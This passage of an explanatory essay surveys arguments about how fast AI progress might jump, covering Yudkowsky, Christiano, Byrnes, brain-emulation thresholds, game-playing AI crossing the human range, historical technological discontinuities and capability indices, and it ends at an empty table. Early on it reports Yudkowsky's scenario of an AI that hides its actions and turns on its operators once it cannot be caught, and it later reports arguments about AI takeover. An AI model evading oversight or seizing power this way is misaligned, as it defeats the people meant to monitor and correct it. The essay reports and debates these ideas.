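Yudkowsky's main reply is that earlier versions can exist without mattering much. An hour before Fermi's reactor could sustain a reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, but it produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80 per cent slower than the first successful aircraft. He knew of no company that had 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, and of no currency that came a year before Bitcoin with most of its design and a tenth of its transactions.

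He gives two reasons to expect the same of AI. First, law and bureaucracy might stop weaker systems from having much effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes up most of the time, and a machine that can build houses doesn't help where building them is illegal. Second, an AI that wanted to act against its operators would do nothing if it could hide only 95 per cent of its actions, because it would expect to get caught, but it might act at once if it could hide everything. A small gain in ability would then cause a very large change in behaviour. Yudkowsky therefore expected economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

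These arguments about impact are better than his arguments about ability. Products do often fail until they are good enough, and regulators can delay even a very good one. But the arguments don't show that laboratories would see no steady improvement in the technology itself, and Yudkowsky at times concedes that there might be plenty. He and Christiano could watch the same smooth rise in test scores and disagree about whether it gave anybody useful warning. Their economic predictions do conflict. A four-year doubling of world output before any one-year doubling would refute Yudkowsky's. A takeover or a one-year doubling that came first would refute Christiano's, but too late for anyone to prepare.

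### Versions that survive language models

If language models continue to improve in small steps until they far exceed people, the case for a jump will look much weaker. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks they won't get that far. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a different kind of AI, based on how human brains learn, could arrive suddenly even after years of gradual progress in language models.

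Byrnes begins with the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which seems to use more or less the same learning method throughout. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet humans with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. He thinks language models lack this core and get most of their ability by imitating human writing. Imitation gives them impressive skills early, but it is unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know.

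An AI with the missing core would develop the other way round. Byrnes compares it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get the program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it far better than one. He expects brain-like AI to seem irrelevant for a long time, because it can't draw on human knowledge as easily as a language model can. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence might take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research, and no more than about two calendar years. It might even get from one to the other in a single training run. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, allows millions of person-years for the same gap, he says.

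Such an AI would still be built from scratch, not copied from a brain. It would also need far less computing power than most people expect, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could then train one, and that superintelligence might appear before the developers had finished testing, in a world otherwise much like today's.

Byrnes's argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on self-improvement. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, people who expect language models to take off quickly usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that optimisation power will rise even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone finds the right design, so an ordinary amount of human effort would be enough for a fast takeoff.

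Someone who shares Christiano's outlook could answer that, before AI reaches human level, developers will use speed, copying and extra hardware to make up for whatever it still lacks. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every ingredient. He says slow progress would require an obstacle that lets a brain-like AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly when somebody could have invented them years earlier, though he cites Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions.

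He can't think of an obstacle, but that is weak evidence because, by his own account, nobody knows how the cortex works. His estimate of computing power also rests on his opinions about what the brain computes. AlphaZero may be a misleading guide too, because a board game has fixed rules and the winner is known immediately, so a program can practise millions of times quickly. Starting a company or testing a drug is slower, and that delay might be the obstacle he is looking for. But steady progress in language models doesn't refute his argument, because he predicts a jump in a different technology.

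Byrnes has since changed his mind a little. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he says that language models can now do more than he would earlier have guessed if pressed. He also withdraws his claim that they would "plateau", because they may keep improving in some respects while staying behind people in others. He still doubts that they can build new concepts on top of other new concepts without limit. He thinks that millions of them sealed in a box for thousands of years, with no new data from outside, would not develop science as humans did.

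That is hard to test, but he gives a smaller example. He doubts that a language model could develop a new mathematical concept and then spend months building a field on it while the new knowledge remained only in the text it was working from. If language models did this over long periods without people correcting them, he would lose one of his main reasons for expecting a new kind of AI. He would be wrong about suddenness if brain-like AI arrived but spent many years as a useful, improving product before it overtook people.

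Yudkowsky has moved the emphasis away from speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a case that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. They argue that developers can test their safety methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, but will eventually have to rely on those methods with an AI that is strong enough to do so. If the methods failed then, nobody would be left to try again, even if that AI were only slightly more capable than the last one.

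Critics reply that the danger at that moment would come from a fast takeoff in one laboratory. If progress were gradual and many groups kept pace, any new AI would face others nearly as capable, and it might fail to take over even if its developers had made a mistake. Gradual progress alone would not count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Better evidence against it would be safety methods that kept working, with little change, as AI systems gained real opportunities to seize power and did not take them. Their argument also applies to emulations, even though these start at human level, because a growing population of them could at some point first become strong enough to take over.

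## Whether emulation would itself arrive suddenly

Hanson argued for years that no single AI project would leap from obscurity to overwhelming power, but he accepted that emulation might bring such a leap. He said so in a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion, which Hanson opposed, that the first groups to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs.

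*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a transcript in which an audience member asked whether a machine that could take over the world would come from one place or from a broad effort. Hanson admitted that whole brain emulation fitted Yudkowsky's concerns much better than the other scenarios did. He said that an emulation's makers have nothing of value until it works, but once it works, it is as capable as a person and they can make many copies. Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky's restatement that even if laboratories all over the world were improving emulation technology, the output of the emulation would go through "a sharp threshold".

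Hanson didn't think the threshold alone would make anyone dangerously powerful. The first group to succeed would also need computing cheap enough to run a great many copies at once. When Yudkowsky asked whether this was more likely than not, Hanson said it depended on which technology was ready last. He thought computing would probably still be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

### A nearly correct copy

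Hanson compared emulation to a signal from aliens, which is noise until someone works out the code and then delivers everything the aliens have to teach. Yudkowsky compared it to a telephone number, which doesn't work if only 90 per cent of the digits are right.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how steady progress could produce such a threshold. Suppose a piece of work takes 1,000 mental steps in a row, and a single wrong step ruins it. An emulation that gets one step in 100 wrong will succeed about four times in 100,000 attempts. If its makers cut the error rate to one in 1,000, it will succeed 37 per cent of the time, and at one in 10,000, 90 per cent of the time. The previous tenfold improvement, from one error in ten steps to one in 100, would have made no visible difference.

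The threshold is less sharp if a mind can notice and repair its own mistakes, as people do. Brains also tolerate some kinds of damage. People can lose a good deal of brain tissue and still talk and reason. Learning seems more delicate, because some sedatives or a few nights without sleep can disrupt it. An early emulation might therefore hold a sensible conversation for a minute but remember none of it. It would be a poor employee but might still be of some use.

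Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* asks whether Christiano's general argument, that people make crude versions of things before good ones, would also apply to emulation. It already does for animals. Asimov Press reports that the 2024 fruit fly model reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming reasonably well, but its makers had to silence most of the virtual brain, and it could not fly, socialise or learn. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, measured by how closely a model's predictions match a real brain.

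So accuracy will probably improve gradually, but usefulness may not, because nobody would hire a human emulation with gaps equivalent to the fly's. Hanson's threshold is plausible as a claim about when emulations become worth paying for, although their usefulness may increase steeply rather than all at once.

### Copying a finished design

Grace raised a related puzzle in 2014, in the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. She wrote that technological progress is almost always fairly smooth, but emulation looks like an exception because it would in effect steal a technology that evolution had already finished. She compared this to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation kept locked up nearby. People's lock-picking tools might improve a little every year but yield no nanotechnology until the lock opened, when people would get all of it at once.

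She was puzzled that many people also expected a jump from AI built from scratch, for entirely different reasons. If jumps are rare, it would be odd for both main routes to superintelligence to have one. She asked whether the two routes had something in common that explained this, whether it was a coincidence, or whether she was overstating how smooth progress usually is.

Several replies discussed that last possibility. One commenter mentioned Nimbus, a cipher whose designer believed that breaking it would take as much work as trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Less than a year after its publication, somebody broke it in about 2¹⁰ steps. Another commenter suggested the world's tallest buildings as an example, but Grace answered that a new record usually beat the old one by about 10 per cent, and that the latest had beaten it by about 60 per cent. She said that people who predict a jump in AI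 seem to mean an improvement of more than 100 times within a short period.

In answer to Grace's question about a common cause, another commenter suggested that both routes involve intelligence acting on itself. Grace replied that this would speed things up only if the new intelligence produced more intelligence. Emulations might do that once they existed, but this feedback can't explain a leap from no emulation to the first one.

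The most useful reply objected that there are many intermediate positions between copying a brain blindly and understanding it fully. As neuroscientists learn more, they could simplify emulations, reproduce particular human abilities, or borrow principles for other AI, all before an emulation was cheap enough to replace a worker. The commenter still guessed that emulation was especially likely to cause a big jump, which would happen if scientists still understood the brain poorly when imaging and computing became good enough to copy it. But the same reasoning made emulation itself less likely, because engineers who learned from the brain might build advanced AI first.

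Grace accepted that there was a continuum, but she still expected a jump because she thought that, over much of it, a large part of the benefit would come from copying well. She also said she couldn't think of anything else that people try to copy from an animal in this way. That weakens the argument somewhat, since there is no record of similar projects to check it against. The nearest example is perhaps the Human Genome Project, which another commenter suggested. Its researchers spent most of their time improving their sequencing machines, then read the largest share of the genome in the final year. Progress was very fast by then, but people could watch it happening.

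### After the first working copy

In "Emulations Go Foom", a post from the 2008 blog debate, Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, but eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. That group's rivals would be no more than about a year behind, he thought, because there can't be many different ways to emulate a brain.

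Hanson expected the leading project to then cut the cost of its emulation by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, after which savings would become hard to find. Sales would begin when an emulation cost well under the wages of some profession. Regulators might take months or years to approve it, and firms would need time to reorganise. He thought that the winner might earn trillions of dollars, and that its home country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but that neither could take over the world.

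Carl Shulman answered the same day in a guest post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He pointed out that the people who know best how to improve an emulation are the engineers who built it. As soon as a copy of one of them costs less to run than a human engineer's salary, the project can stop hiring and start copying. Its progress then depends on how much hardware it can get. Shulman wrote this as an equation:

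d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is knowledge, measured in researcher-years already spent on the design, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Since better designs run more efficiently, *e* depends on *s*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times as much hardware makes it double ten times as fast. If *e* rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time.

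Shulman's main point was that *h* could increase enormously overnight. A government could give the project a large share of the country's data centres, which he thought would be enough to run many millions of copies. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 people spent ten years building the first emulation. Two million copies would do the same 20,000 researcher-years of work in under four days. Diminishing returns would make some of that labour less productive, and some experiments can't be hurried, but Shulman still expected the gains to multiply.

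Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He said a group that is good at making emulations will become rich, but anyone with money can invest in making them cheaper. Shulman replied that the leader's money would buy far more research than anyone else's, because only the leader could run emulated researchers for just the cost of the hardware. Shulman seems right as long as the leader can keep its method secret. If rivals are a year behind and secrets leak, as Hanson expected, the advantage won't last long, though a year could be enough if the copies are numerous and fast.

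Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about who would win, and Hanson didn't expect a slow change either. He expected emulations to speed up the whole world economy soon after they became cheap, and perhaps again a few years later. In the 2011 debate he said that they differed over how local the change would be at the start, not over how fast it might eventually become.

### Why the last requirement matters

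Shulman's scenario requires a great deal of hardware to be available when emulation first becomes cheap. That depends on the order in which scanning, neuron models and computing power become good enough.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will already have a scan and a working model but no computer that can run them. The first emulation will then use all the hardware its owners can afford, and they will be able to run a second only when prices fall. If something else comes last, hardware prices will fall in the meantime. If computing per dollar doubles every *d* years and has been sufficient for *w* years, the budget that would once have paid for one emulation will pay for 2^(*w*/*d*). With a doubling every two years and a wait of 20 years, that budget will pay for 1,024 emulations as soon as emulation becomes possible.

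Sandberg built his 2014 simulation around this race. The date when computing is ready depends on how much biological detail a brain model needs and on the hardware budget. He drew the level of detail at random around that of detailed electrical models of neurons, and assumed a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion. He had computing improve along curves that were fitted to past data and eventually flatten out. For scanning, he assumed that serious work would start within 30 years and then take about ten more. He gave neuroscience the same start but a much wider spread, because he saw no good way to predict it.

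Among the futures in which emulation arrived, it did so by 2064 in half and before 2040 in 2.4 per cent. The table shows the share of futures in which each requirement was the last to be met, using Sandberg's main data on computing costs and an older set.

| Last requirement | Main data | Older data | Emulations per $1 million on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Between 0.001 and 1 |
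| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Possibly a vast number |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Possibly a vast number |

In the most extreme tenth of the distribution, a million dollars bought at least 10¹⁶ emulations, more than a million for every person alive. In these futures, the brain is surprisingly simple, but nobody realises it until computers are extremely cheap. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. His results also depend a good deal on the assumed trend in computing. When he used a plain exponential curve, which rises more slowly than recent progress, the median date moved to 2115, computing power was usually the last requirement to be met, and the overhang was generally mild.

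The order in which the technologies are ready also affects how much warning people get. If computing power comes last, emulations of smaller animals would work first and show what was coming. Hanson wasn't very worried about scanning coming last, because he expected a big consortium to form and pay for the final scan once it was cheap enough. He worried more about neuron models coming last, since nobody could tell when someone would solve that problem.

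Current evidence suggests that neuron models may well come last. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, maps of ever-larger brains are becoming feasible, but recordings of single neurons will cover only a small part of those brains for the foreseeable future. Researchers will therefore still have to work out how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Meanwhile, the estimated cost of scanning has fallen sharply. An Asimov Press essay by Max Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, put the cost of mapping a mouse brain at more than $7 billion, mostly to pay people to check the tracing of neurons. Schons now thinks that $100 million and about five years might be enough, thanks to better microscopy, coloured protein labels and tracing software.

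A sensible research programme could still make the last stage of developing emulation more orderly. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to find out which biological details matter in worms, fish and flies before attempting mammals. If that works, scanning a whole human brain will come last after all, once people know how to model neurons. There could still be a large overhang of computing power, but people would expect it.

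### What one emulation would need

A rough estimate from 2026 is that emulating one human would take about 20,000 H100-equivalents of hardware, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. An H100-equivalent is hardware that does as much work as one H100, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers. An AI model wrote most of the detailed calculations behind the estimate, so the figures need checking.

The calculation starts from one of Zanichelli and colleagues' more detailed neuron models, which needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of the required kind a second, so the arithmetic alone takes roughly 200,000 chips. Moving data in and out of memory raises the number to between 400,000 and a million. The estimate then falls sharply, mainly because most neurons fire only a few times a second, and software could skip the computation for a connection until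 a signal reaches it.

After those savings, the limit is the memory needed to store the state of every connection, estimated at 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 20,000 of them hold only 1.6 petabytes. The headline figure is right only if engineers can compress the data by half to two-thirds. Without compression, one emulation would need about 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

Other evidence suggests that 20,000 is optimistic for a detailed model. Schons gives the same number for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons, and says that even this would run slowly because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. The closest thing to a real test was in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, even though the researchers gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of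 its real number of connections. They also had to guess much of the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal-sized brains.

Even on the optimistic figure of 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, today's hardware leaves little room for an emulation explosion. The world is forecast to have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. Each emulation could run at most about five times as fast as a person. The simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, so at five times natural speed the chips have 20 microseconds for each step. They spend about 11 microseconds updating the neurons and the rest passing signals between chips. At ten times natural speed they would have only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough even to update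 the neurons.

Two thousand emulations at that speed would do as much thinking as 10,000 people. If they never slept or took a day off, they would match about 42,000 people who work 40 hours a week. That is enough to staff a large research institute, but it is far short of Shulman's millions, and running them would take every AI chip in the world.

They would also be too expensive to set off his hiring spree. At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, or $8,000 per hour of thought if it runs at five times natural speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, one-fortieth as much. If computing prices halved every two years, closing that gap would take almost 11 years. It might take only months if Hanson was right that engineers could quickly make a working emulation hundreds of times cheaper.

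But emulation won't arrive on today's hardware. Schons guesses that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. If the world's stock of AI chips only doubled every two years after 2026, by 2046 it could run about two million emulations at the same 20,000 chips each, and Shulman's scenario would look possible again. The overhang grows with each year researchers spend on neuron models. The shortage of chips makes a gradual start likely only if somebody solves the biology soon.

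### Which parts would be gradual

The techniques for brain emulation would improve gradually. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The data rate of brain recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. The last stage would also take time because it involves physical work, even with help from very capable AI. In the 2026 estimate, growing and testing neurons, trying the method on mice, and then slicing and imaging a human brain would take about six months at the very best, and more realistically over a year. Specialists should therefore notice that a human emulation is close, but an employer or a finance minister could easily miss it, because emulations would have done nothing useful up to that point.

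Brain emulation would involve almost no gradual passage through human level, since a faithful copy starts at its donor's level. If early copies couldn't form memories, the transition might take some years. High running costs would delay the point at which copies competed with people for work, but wouldn't make them less capable.

The hardest part to predict is how quickly emulations would grow in number and ability after the first one. If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, their number and speed can grow only as fast as hardware and software improve, which could take decades. If that computing power was available long before, millions of copies might start work within weeks of the first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that an uploaded person could become very powerful by modifying their own mind as well as by thinking faster. Yudkowsky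 suspected that the two would go together, arguing in his 2008 exchange with Hanson that anyone who understood an emulation well enough to make it a thousand times cheaper could also make it smarter.

Emulations might have some of their impact before they were useful. The economist James Miller suggested in 2008 that somebody would build the first one at a loss, for the prestige. With $300 million, a group could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, enough to prove that the emulation worked even if it ran at a tenth of human speed. Everyone would then expect cheap emulations within their lifetimes. Miller thought governments would spend trillions on the race and society would change radically, years before emulations did much of the world's work.

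He assumed that emulations would be the first machines able to do human work. If AI can already do that work, the threshold may hardly matter outside neuroscience. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Few owners would choose the emulation unless they needed that particular person.

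## How long AI took to cross the human range before language models

Unlike a faithful emulation, AI built from scratch has to pass through the human range, and programs had done so at several tasks before language models existed. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists case studies of such crossings, though in October 2022 it was a stub with no overall analysis. Katja Grace, who ran the project, discussed the results in Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview. She said that as far as she could tell, though she hadn't checked systematically, AI commonly takes decades to go from a mediocre human level at a task to beating everyone. People often assume it happens much faster, she said.

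| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner's rating | 2006, above the best human rating | About 49 years |
| English draughts | About 1956, beats novices | 1994, wins the world title | About 38 years |
| Go | By 1987, better than a beginner | 2017, beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998, beats a new player | 2018, beats a strong professional | About 20 years |
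| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 2012, better than an untrained person | 2015, better than a trained person | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy (diagnosis from eye images) | 1996, already just below expert level | 2016, level with specialists | 20 years for the last part of the range |

### Chess, with different starting and finishing lines

Chess has the best records, because players have ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, so a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 per cent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200, and the highest human rating on record at 2882.

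For chess, both the starting and finishing dates are uncertain. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a 1957 program a rating of about 800, without naming a source. It was probably the Bernstein program, the first that could play a complete game. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The finish could be 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player. AI Impacts prefers 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's human record of 2851. It counts from 1957, which gives 49 years. Other combinations of these dates give between 40 and 56 years.

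The level chosen as the bottom of the human range matters much more. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* takes the best program each year from a Swedish rating list, which begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631. That program was already better than an average player, so the crossing from average to champion took a little over two decades. If ratings then rose in a straight line to Rybka's, they gained about 58 points a year. Programs would have reached professional level around 1994 and passed Kasparov's rating 11 years later. Going from 2700, the level of a leading grandmaster, to Kasparov's rating would have taken less than three years, so someone who ignored chess programs until they could challenge grandmasters would have seen a very sudden change.

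Progress in chess didn't slow down or speed up much at human level. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, an average gain of 47 points a year after 2006. Bostrom's image of a train that passes the human station without slowing is about right for chess, but programs took half a century to cross the human range. Comparisons between human and machine ratings are approximate, because a rating depends on the opponents a player has faced.

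The speed also depended on hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that computing power explains 30 to 50 per cent of recent gains and better algorithms the rest. Chess programmers mostly had to wait for faster computers, so a developer who could suddenly afford a hundred times as much hardware might have moved a program through part of the range more quickly.

### Long crossings with short endings

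For much of the time AI took to cross the human range in draughts, few researchers were working on the game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a program on television. In 1962 the program won a game against a player whose reputation IBM exaggerated. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the win gave people the false impression that draughts was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

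The University of Alberta's own program, Chinook, then made rapid progress. The university's *Project Milestones* dates the start of the project to 1989, and Chinook earned the right to challenge for the world title a year later. It narrowly lost the match in 1992. It won the title in 1994, after six draws, when the champion Marion Tinsley withdrew because he was ill. By 1996 it was far ahead of the strongest human players in the US championship. The crossing took 38 years, or about 11 if only the years of serious work count (1956 to 1962 and 1989 to 1994).

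The evidence for Go is weaker at the bottom of the human range than at the top. Early programs didn't play in rated tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Filan estimates that programs took roughly 15 years to go from good amateur to the best human level, about half the time they took to cross the full range.

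In October 2017 DeepMind presented a new version of AlphaGo that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. On the Elo scale, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(89 ÷ 11), or about 363 points, in five months. At their average pace across the human range, chess programs took more than eight years to gain that much. A match between two closely related programs may exaggerate the difference, but Go programs clearly made a burst of progress at the end of a slow crossing.

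### Weaker cases

The StarCraft figure combines dates from two games. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, takes the start date from private conversations with programmers, who thought a bot could beat a newcomer to the original game as soon as it came out in 1998. The end date comes from the sequel, StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional in 2018 who ranked about 13th that year.

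AlphaStar had not reached the top of the human range in 2019. It placed in the top 0.15 per cent of 90,000 players on the European servers, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so more than 100 people could still have ranked above it. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, also reports complaints that it won by giving commands faster and more accurately than any person could. A rule limiting its speed would have changed what counted as reaching the top of the human range.

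The one fast crossing was on ImageNet, where a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows and passes if one of them matches the label. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task, and their median score was 81 per cent. The program AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 84.7 per cent. In 2015 another program scored 95.5 per cent, compared with 94.9 per cent for a person who had practised on hundreds of images.

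The starting date could easily be earlier or later, because only five untrained people were tested. The weakest scored 74 per cent, which the best program matched in 2011, and the strongest scored 89 per cent, which no program beat until 2014. The crossing took between one and four years, depending on whose score marks the start. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that followed up the AI Impacts studies, also gets four years by counting from twice the human error rate to half of it. It adds that about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so the small difference between 5.1 and 4.5 per cent doesn't prove that the program was better than the person at recognising images.

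Grace suggested that ImageNet might differ from chess because evolution made nearly everyone good at recognising things. People start out bad at chess and improve with years of effort, so the gap between a novice and a champion is large.

The retinopathy study covers only the upper end of the human range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye specialists on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they clear. Specialists averaged 82 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. The first program, in 1996, scored 88.4 and 83.5, and a Google program in 2016 scored 97.5 and 93.4. Johnson describes the interval as around ten years, although the dates are twenty years apart.

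Programs that did well in one study didn't always do well elsewhere. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent, and most did no better than human graders.

### How often technologies jump

A long crossing could still contain a jump, so AI Impacts also looked for jumps directly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in technology, or 37 by another of its counts. It measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the time that actually passed. In its example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later it reaches 800. The rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the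 discontinuity is 95 years.

A discontinuity counted as substantial if it equaled more than 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as large if it equaled more than 100. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one substantial discontinuity. There were 88 in all, many of them from sparse or erratic data. Only ten events produced a large discontinuity that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

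- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier materials

Four of these broke records for crossing the Atlantic, and Grace explains why such records are prone to jumps. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast liner, but only for a few hundred feet. Aircraft gradually became faster and flew further, but this didn't affect the record until 1919, when one could fly the whole way. The record speed then rose about fourfold. Hanson's threshold for emulation works the same way, with accuracy in place of range.

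Discontinuities were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends measuring how well a product did its main job had a large discontinuity. This is evidence for gradual progress in AI if developers aim for general usefulness and measure it.

The two AI trends in the survey were smooth. Chess ratings had no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was two years old. But the survey's completed case studies don't include Go, the most likely exception in AI. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a project list in which AI Impacts called recent Go programs a "particularly important" possible discontinuity.

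The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so their figures probably overstate how common jumps are. The results also depend on what they measured and how they extended the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that also fitted the data. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in cost. A critic commenting on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can make a historic jump disappear by picking a convenient measure and time window.

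A jump may also be the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### From single tasks to general ability

The crossing times are good evidence against the idea that AI always quickly surpasses people once it reaches beginner level. They also cast some doubt on the claim that the human range is narrow. Filan asked Grace why machines took so long when human minds are so alike. She answered that wheelbarrows of the same design can range from excellent to useless, depending on what is broken. He suggested that people might still differ little in their ability to learn, since much of the variation in chess comes from practice.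 She replied that many enthusiasts never get near the top. But the narrow-range argument is about general intelligence, and a chess program couldn't use its skill to learn anything else.

If general ability is a collection of separate skills, as Hanson thought, and each takes about 30 years to cross the human range from a different starting date, the whole collection will take longer than 30 years. But if one system learns all the skills by the same method, a better method could improve them together. The decades that different teams spent on draughts and Go would then be a poor guide to how long general ability will take.

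The later crossings in the table are shorter, partly because of when the studies were written and perhaps also because AI has been speeding up. A study from 2020 can include a crossing that began in 2012 and took three years, but not one that began then and will take thirty. The data are also biased against very fast crossings, because a machine that goes straight from useless to superhuman leaves no intermediate scores to collect. Even when programs improved gradually, testers often didn't compare them with weaker players. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that poker programs played almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. In limit hold'em, one form of the game, it could date only the passage from above average in 1997 to superhuman in 2015.

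People also designed every improvement to these systems' basic methods. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned entirely by playing against itself, so a single training run took it from novice to superhuman, but its developers had written the learning algorithm. Rybka's skill at chess did not help in writing a better chess program. The half-century that chess programs took to cross the human range is therefore not a minimum for an AI that could help design its successor.

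## How steadily language models have gained ability

Unlike a chess or Go program, a language model learns many tasks by the same method, so a new release can improve on most of them at once. Researchers have therefore combined results from many tasks into single scales. The two best-known scales show fairly steady progress since 2023, though scores on some individual tests rose from near zero to above the human average in less than a year.

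### An index built from many tests

One test can't measure several years of progress, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by linking 37 overlapping tests. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and assumes that

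expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. It can compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Scores differ slightly between editions of the index, and a table from Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 126.2. In that table, 18 models held the record in turn, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, and each beat the previous one by an average of 2.1 points. Some of these models appear here.

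| Release | Model | Index | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
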